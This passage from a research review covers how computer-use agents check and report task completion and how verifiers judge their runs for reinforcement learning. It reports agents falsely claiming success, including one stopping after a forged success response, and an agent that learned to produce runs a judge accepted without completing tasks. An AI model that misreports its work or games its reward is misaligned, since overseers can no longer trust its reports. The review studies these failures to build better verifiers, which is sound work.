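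As with BOBA-Bench, the ratio doesn't count faults that the agent repaired along the way. The gate sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and 6 of those ended fully correct. When Yang and colleagues removed the gate, full success fell from 26.9% to 23.1% and average partial credit from 61.6% to 57.5%. The drop in full success is about four tasks, so chance could explain it.

The gate is good at catching missing, unsaved or misplaced results but poor at catching wrong values. Yang and colleagues traced 38 of the 79 imperfect tasks to the agent's reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. A checker that reads the same source in the same way will reach the same wrong answer. A second reading does sometimes help, as in a task with 40 customer records where the gate worked out every status again and found one that the agent had taken from an outdated record. Another 14 failures were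 structural faults that the gate should have caught.

### When the agent has only the screen

When an agent can't access an application's files or data, for example because the application runs on a remote machine, it can still check more than the last screenshot. It can select a cell to reveal the formula, scroll to hidden rows, or leave a settings page and come back. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have turned on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. A separate verifier explored the interface after the run and found that the task had failed. Such checks require care, because clicking the switch to test it would change the setting.

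For image editing or page layout, the appearance is the result, so the agent should check the screen. Yang and colleagues expect no advantage from reading stored data in these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse on OSWorld 2.0 without the screen, earning 45.9% partial credit with only a command line, compared with 54.8% when it worked through the screen.

In VLAA-GUI, the agent turns the request into conditions it can check on the screen and reviews them at every step. When they all appear to hold, the system calls the same model separately to reread the request and look for missing evidence. This second check requires visible confirmation of any save, export or sent message, and a screen that has stopped changing.

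On 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps, these checks reduced false successes from 105 to 91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only from 102 to 100 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most failed tasks still ended in a false success (92% for Sonnet and 86% for Gemini). Overall success rose from 68.8% to 71.7% for Sonnet and from 67.3% to 68.8% for Gemini. But with a limit of 50 steps, Gemini succeeded more often without the checks (66.0% against 63.1%), possibly because the checks used steps needed for the task itself.

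The benefit was larger on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, where the checks raised Gemini's success from 51.3% to 60.4% within 50 steps, and from 11.6% to 32.6% on office tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a visible sign may be a poor substitute for a condition that the screen doesn't show. If there is no visible sign of a condition, the agent should report it as unverified.

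### Stopping too late

An agent trained to be cautious about declaring completion may keep acting after the task is done. In the blind users' study, an agent created the new Excel sheet the user had asked for, but kept pressing the button until the workbook had several extra sheets. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measured this failure to stop in agents that move around and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported completion in 201 of them, and mostly kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal without reporting completion in only 4 episodes.

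*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) shows how reducing one failure can increase the other. When a small model proposes to stop, the software samples four more actions from the same screen and lets the agent stop only if all of them agree. The table gives average results for OpenCUA-7B on 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps.

| Rule for accepting "done" | Tasks solved (%) | False successes | Runs that hit the step limit |
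|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first proposal | 26.1 | 241 | 19 |
| Majority of samples agree | 27.2 | 232 | 29 |
| All samples agree | 30.6 | 172 | 65 |

The strictest rule prevented about 70 false successes but added only about 16 correct results, and 45 more runs hit the limit. The extra samples show only whether the model consistently chooses to stop, and they add no new evidence about the task.

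With another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, sampling at every step cut false successes from 97 to 44 but lowered the success rate from 35.3% to 23.5%, because far more runs hit the limit. Measuring only false successes would have made this look like an improvement.

Telling the agent that it has stopped too early may not help either. When a verifier rejected Qwen's claim of completion and explained why, the model repeated the claim 73.4% of the time. Small models may need training in both when to run a check and what to do after it fails.

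*MMBench-GUI* (2025) suggests penalising every superfluous action, or having the agent estimate which sub-goals remain and stop when there are none. A penalty on all extra actions would also discourage useful checks. It would be safer to penalise only actions that change something after the end conditions have been met, since reopening a file takes little time, whereas pressing "New sheet" again damages the result.

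### Training the agent to collect evidence before stopping

SmartSnap trains the agent that performs a task to also prove that it has finished. Cai and colleagues used Android tasks, such as recording an expense or switching on a dark theme. After reaching the goal, the agent can take extra actions to get better evidence. For example, after recording an expense, it can open the list of transactions to confirm that the entry is there.

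The agent then submits a short message and the numbers of the steps that support it. Each piece of evidence consists of an action and the phone's response, copied from the log, so the agent can't invent it. A separate judging model sees only this evidence and must not assume anything that is missing from it. The reward has four parts:

- Relevant evidence earns 0.2, even if it shows that the task failed.
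- Evidence that proves success earns another 0.8, if the judge accepts it in at least two of three readings.
- A badly formatted answer costs 1.
- Each additional piece of evidence carries a small penalty, so the agent can't bury the judge in screens.

If the task is to turn off Wi-Fi, a screen that shows Wi-Fi still on would earn the 0.2 reward. This gives the agent a reason to look at the right setting even when it has failed. However, Cai and colleagues trained with GRPO, so when every rollout in a group fails, relevant evidence of failure could get as large an advantage as a correct result would in a group where only some rollouts fail.

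Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated runs in which two larger models completed the tasks and submitted evidence. Cai and colleagues compared this with imitating an existing set of runs without evidence on the same 726 tasks.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Imitation without evidence (%) | Imitation with evidence (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
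| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 34.8 |

These are success rates on the 138 test tasks of AndroidLab. Every model did better after imitating runs with evidence than after imitating runs without it. Reinforcement learning raised all four models' success rates further, though Qwen2.5 7B gained only about 0.3 points. The agents took fewer turns as training went on, so they didn't improve simply by checking for longer. By the end they submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task.

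The results don't establish that collecting evidence caused the gains. The two sets of imitation runs came from different sources, and Cai and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning without the evidence requirement. They also report success rates but not false successes, so the agents may have become better at the tasks without becoming better at recognising failure. Llama learned to submit only its last screen, which the researchers consider weak evidence. The agents read a text description of the screen, so agents that work from screenshots might gain less.

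The reward can also depend on when the agent stops. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) penalises premature termination, with a larger penalty the earlier the agent stops. This discourages giving up, but an agent could reduce the penalty by taking useless steps first.

An image-generation experiment suggests that the balance between penalties and bonuses affects when a model declares its work done. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model could keep revising an image or declare it done. A wrong declaration carried a penalty of 0.5, and a correct one earned nothing extra. By the earlier formula for claiming success, c / (b + c), the model should then stop only when it is certain. Adding a bonus for correct declarations, and a penalty for editing an image that was already right, lowered the break-even confidence to 50%. Accuracy fell from 82%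 to 79%, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were wrong images that the model had declared done. In desktop tasks, using the penalty alone might instead produce agents that never stop, so developers should track both false declarations and failures to stop during training.

Luo and colleagues' training method for command-line agents doesn't require a reward or penalty for stopping, because the model learns by imitating how a stronger model checks and repairs the weaker model's unfinished work. Of the average gain on Terminal-Bench, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agents did afterwards. The trained agents turned a correct solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs. They also needed 12–36% fewer turns than the untrained models on tasks that both could solve, though they wrote more in each turn. A similar method could work for desktop tasks. The stronger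 model would take over at the screen where the weaker one would have stopped, reopen the file and finish whatever is missing.

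## Judging computer-use runs so that they can be rewarded

Few computer-use tasks come with scripts like OSWorld's that inspect the final state. To train an agent on the rest, a developer needs a verifier that works from other evidence. The agent's closing statement is the easiest evidence to get, but rewarding the agent based on it would teach the agent to claim success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks altered to make them harder. Four of six text-based agents ended 99–100% of these runs with the completion action, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status.

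### How false positives affect training

Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, and a verifier accepts 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. It rewards 27 successes and 7 failures, so about one in five rewarded runs (7 of 34) actually failed. With the same verifier, this share depends heavily on the agent's success rate.

| Runs that succeed, of 100 | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Rewarded runs that failed |
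|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 30 | 27 | 7 | 21% |
| 60 | 54 | 4 | 7% |

GRPO makes false positives especially harmful on hard tasks. When all eight rollouts of a task fail, the model should learn nothing from them, but a verifier that accepts 10% of failures has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct rollout, and training strongly reinforces whatever made the failure look like a success.

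Rejecting a successful run seems to do less damage than rewarding a failed one. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that false positives had the greater effect on training. They suggest that a positive reward shows the agent what to do, while a negative one gives less specific guidance.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct the reward for known error rates:

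corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − m − f)

The verdict is 1 or 0, f is the share of failures the verifier accepts, and m is the share of successes it rejects. In the example, an accepted run earns 1.125 and a rejected run earns −0.125, so the reward averages 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones. But each wrongly accepted run still earns 1.125. In GRPO, normalisation also cancels the correction if the error rates are the same for every rollout in a group. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO instead.

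### Scripts, screenshots and recordings

| Verifier | What it can see | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted state check | The files, settings or records its author chose | Someone has to write and maintain one for each task | Rejects valid results the author did not expect |
| Model that reads the last screenshot | The request and the final screen | One model call | Accepts unsaved or partial work |
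| Model that reads the whole run | The recorded screens, and often the actions | Rises with the length of the run | Overlooks the decisive screen or relies on the agent's account |
| Verifier that explores the machine | Stored data and the live interface, often with the recording | Many model calls and access to the machine's final state | Cannot settle some runs, so it withholds rewards |

Scripts can reject successful runs, just as tests for code can reject correct fixes. For *Agentic Reward Modeling*, human reviewers audited the OSWorld scripts' verdicts on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no wrong acceptances, but two reviewers agreed that 34 rejected runs, about a fifth of all rejections, had succeeded. One task was to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because that spelling was not on its list. Scripts also go out of date. Wan,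 Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that an application update can break a script, and new content on a live website can change the right answer.

A model that judges a run from only its last screenshot doesn't need a script for each task, but it makes many more mistakes. In the same audit, one such judge evaluated runs by UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter agent. Of the runs it accepted, 32% had failed, and it rejected 47% of the successful runs.

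A judge that reads the whole run has more evidence but can also be misled in more ways. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs with human labels. The models accepted false successes far more often than they rejected real ones, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. On 284 hard cases, the best model scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The most reliable models were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require.

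ZeroGUI therefore does not show its judge the agent's written responses. Hiding them may help mainly with weak agents. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, adding the agent's account and actions to the screenshots lowered a judge's accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% on UI-TARS runs but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% on Claude runs.

More screenshots can make a judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues gave a small model the one screenshot that showed whether a run had succeeded, then added others from the same run. The model's precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower precision similarly, so the competing content caused the drop rather than the longer input.

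ZeroGUI also runs its judge several times and can require a unanimous verdict. If three readings were independent, requiring all three to agree would cut a false-positive rate of 10% to 0.1%. But a model that reads the same screens again tends to make the same mistake. In *VeriCUA*, using ten readings instead of one raised a judge's accuracy on the hard OSReward cases only from 57.4% to 58.5%.

### The Universal Verifier

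The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reads recorded web runs but looks for evidence on each requirement separately. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric of non-overlapping criteria from the request alone. It does not see the run, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. The verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
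3. It extracts what those screenshots show and drops criteria that do not apply. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, only one of the two purchases counts.
4. It scores the rubric from the action log, then again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
5. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty added to an order.
6. It gives a process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available, and a separate yes-or-no outcome.
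7. It identifies each failure and the step where it happened.

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart. If the agent reports this, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. If it claims to have bought the product, it also loses process points. Scoring process and outcome separately could be useful in training, because an outcome reward alone gives 0 to both the honest report and the false one.

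Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with labels from their own experts on 140 runs and from outside annotators on 106. They also tested two existing judges. WebVoyager reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the action log.

| Verifier and model | Failures accepted, own labels (%) | Failures accepted, outside labels (%) | Successes rejected, own labels (%) | Successes rejected, outside labels (%) |
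|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 28 | 44 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 40 | 33 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 26 | 57 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 31 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64 against the in-house labels and 0.58 against the outside ones. The outside annotators agreed with one another at a similar level (0.53–0.57).

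The 8% is a safer estimate than the 1%, which comes from in-house runs that Rosset and colleagues used while developing the verifier. All the runs came from a 7-billion-parameter agent, and a stronger agent's failures may be harder to detect. The human labels were also uncertain. After reading the verifier's reasons, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

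If 30% of runs succeed, about 21% of the runs the Universal Verifier rewards would be failures at the outside error rates. This share matches the worked example because the verifier accepts fewer failures but also fewer successes. With WebJudge and o4-mini, about half the rewards would be wrong.

### VeriCUA

Unlike the Universal Verifier, *VeriCUA* can inspect the machine after the agent has stopped, as StateAct's finish gate does before accepting a result. It has five steps:

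1. The verifier finds out which applications, folders and databases the machine has.
2. It turns the request into requirements for the final state. "Take one video" means exactly one new video. A folder found in the first step is only a place to look, so the verifier doesn't require the video to be there.
3. It plans two checks for each mandatory requirement, using different routes where possible, such as a file listing and a database query. It can read the machine's data but not change it.
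4. The surrounding software records where each finding came from. The agent's closing message can suggest where to look but cannot confirm a requirement.
5. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but refuting one takes two separate findings. The run succeeds if the verifier confirms every mandatory requirement and fails if it refutes any. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

For recordings, it instead searches up to three times for supporting and contrary evidence. If those searches don't settle the case, it uses an initial judgement based on the last five screenshots and the agent's log.

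*VeriCUA* compares this method with a last-screenshot judge and with scripts that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the percentage of failed runs accepted, then the percentage of successful runs accepted.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 15.4 / 69.7 | 27.9 / 75.0 | 24.8 / 60.0 |
| Model-written script | 16.9 / 84.8 | 25.9 / 78.1 | 21.7 / 72.5 |
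| VeriCUA | 7.7 / 87.9 | 13.9 / 71.3 | 5.4 / 60.0 |

These figures count abstentions as rejections. VeriCUA abstained on 18–30% of runs, and 89–95% of its other verdicts were correct. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false success reports. In one Android task, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. The other two verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database.

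The official OSWorld scripts were probably wrong to reject about 18 of the 28 runs counted as its false positives. Without those, its false-positive rate would fall to about 5%.

Access to stored data mainly helped the verifier reach a decision. On AndroidWorld, using only the screen, it reached a decision on 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. When it could use code to read files and databases, it decided 82% of runs and accepted 87.9% of the successful ones, but it still accepted 3 of 41 failures. A verification pass took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a model-written script.

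### Agentic reward modelling by interaction

The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* saves effort by starting with the evidence that is easiest to check. A separate model summarises what the agent saw and did, leaving out its plans, and the verifier judges this summary together with the last screenshot. If the result is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the interface only if those are insufficient. To verify a book purchase, for example, it could open the order page.

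According to human labels, 6% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the judge accepted had failed, compared with 11.5% of the accepted UI-TARS runs. But the published accuracies imply that the judge had a higher false-positive rate for Claude, accepting about 11% of its failed runs and 5% of UI-TARS's. UI-TARS succeeded in only about 30% of runs, compared with 65% for Claude, so false positives made up a larger share of its accepted runs even though there were fewer of them.

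Removing the verifier's tools for interacting with the machine lowered its agreement with the official scripts from 83.1% to 78.5% on Claude's runs. Verification took 17.4 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for doing the task. Because the verifier can click and type, the paper recommends running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

### Agents trained on these rewards

Neither the Universal Verifier nor VeriCUA has published results from training an agent. Wan and colleagues did train agents, and they compared OSWorld's scripts with three model judges as the source of reward. CUAJudge reads several screenshots at once, and OS-Themis checks milestones. SeekJudge turns the run into a text timeline, then asks questions about one screenshot at a time. During training, the researchers also ran the scripts on every rollout. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

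| Source of reward | Rise in runs the reward source accepted (points) | Rise in runs the scripts accepted (points) | Unconfirmed rise (points) | Success on test tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6 |

CUAJudge's verdicts showed a 30-point improvement, but the scripts confirmed only 5 points of it. The agent had apparently learned to produce runs that CUAJudge accepted without completing many more tasks, though some of the other 25 points may come from valid solutions that the scripts rejected. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but the agent trained with it also improved little. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes training the judge on the current agent's runs as a possible remedy, but says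 that keeping judges reliable through long training is still an open problem.

Across two agents, training on SeekJudge's rewards led to test success 3.3 points higher than training on the scripts' rewards, with a standard error of 1.15 points. But the training and test sets were small, and SeekJudge was not independent of the scripts, because its scores had been calibrated on about 1,000 runs that the scripts had labelled. In one setting without that calibration, SeekJudge still beat the scripts, 36.5% to 30.4%.

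Training UI-TARS on 6,000 generated tasks with the verifier from *Agentic Reward Modeling* raised its OSWorld success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% for the next-best verifier. Sumyk and Kosovan used a small judge that assessed runs from their last screenshot. On Linux, it accepted about a quarter of failed runs and rejected about half of successful ones. Training on its raw verdicts still raised OSWorld success from 28.3% to 41.8%, and training on corrected rewards raised it to 43.2%. The correction brought larger gains on Windows and macOS, but these may be partly due to the change in the size of the rewards.

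None of these experiments reported whether false success fell, and a higher success rate does not show that agents became more honest about their remaining failures. Measuring that honesty would require a verdict that was not used in the reward.

*CaPtain* (2026), which trained agents to control robots, tracked false claims of completion. False claims stayed rare late in training, but the agent increasingly kept checking solved tasks until it ran out of requests. It still solved about 65% of tasks, but the share it both solved and properly finished fell from about 60% to 44%. Solving a task without declaring it finished still earned a reward of 0.25, and the reward gave little credit for the decision to stop. *CaPtain* suggests giving that decision its own training target.
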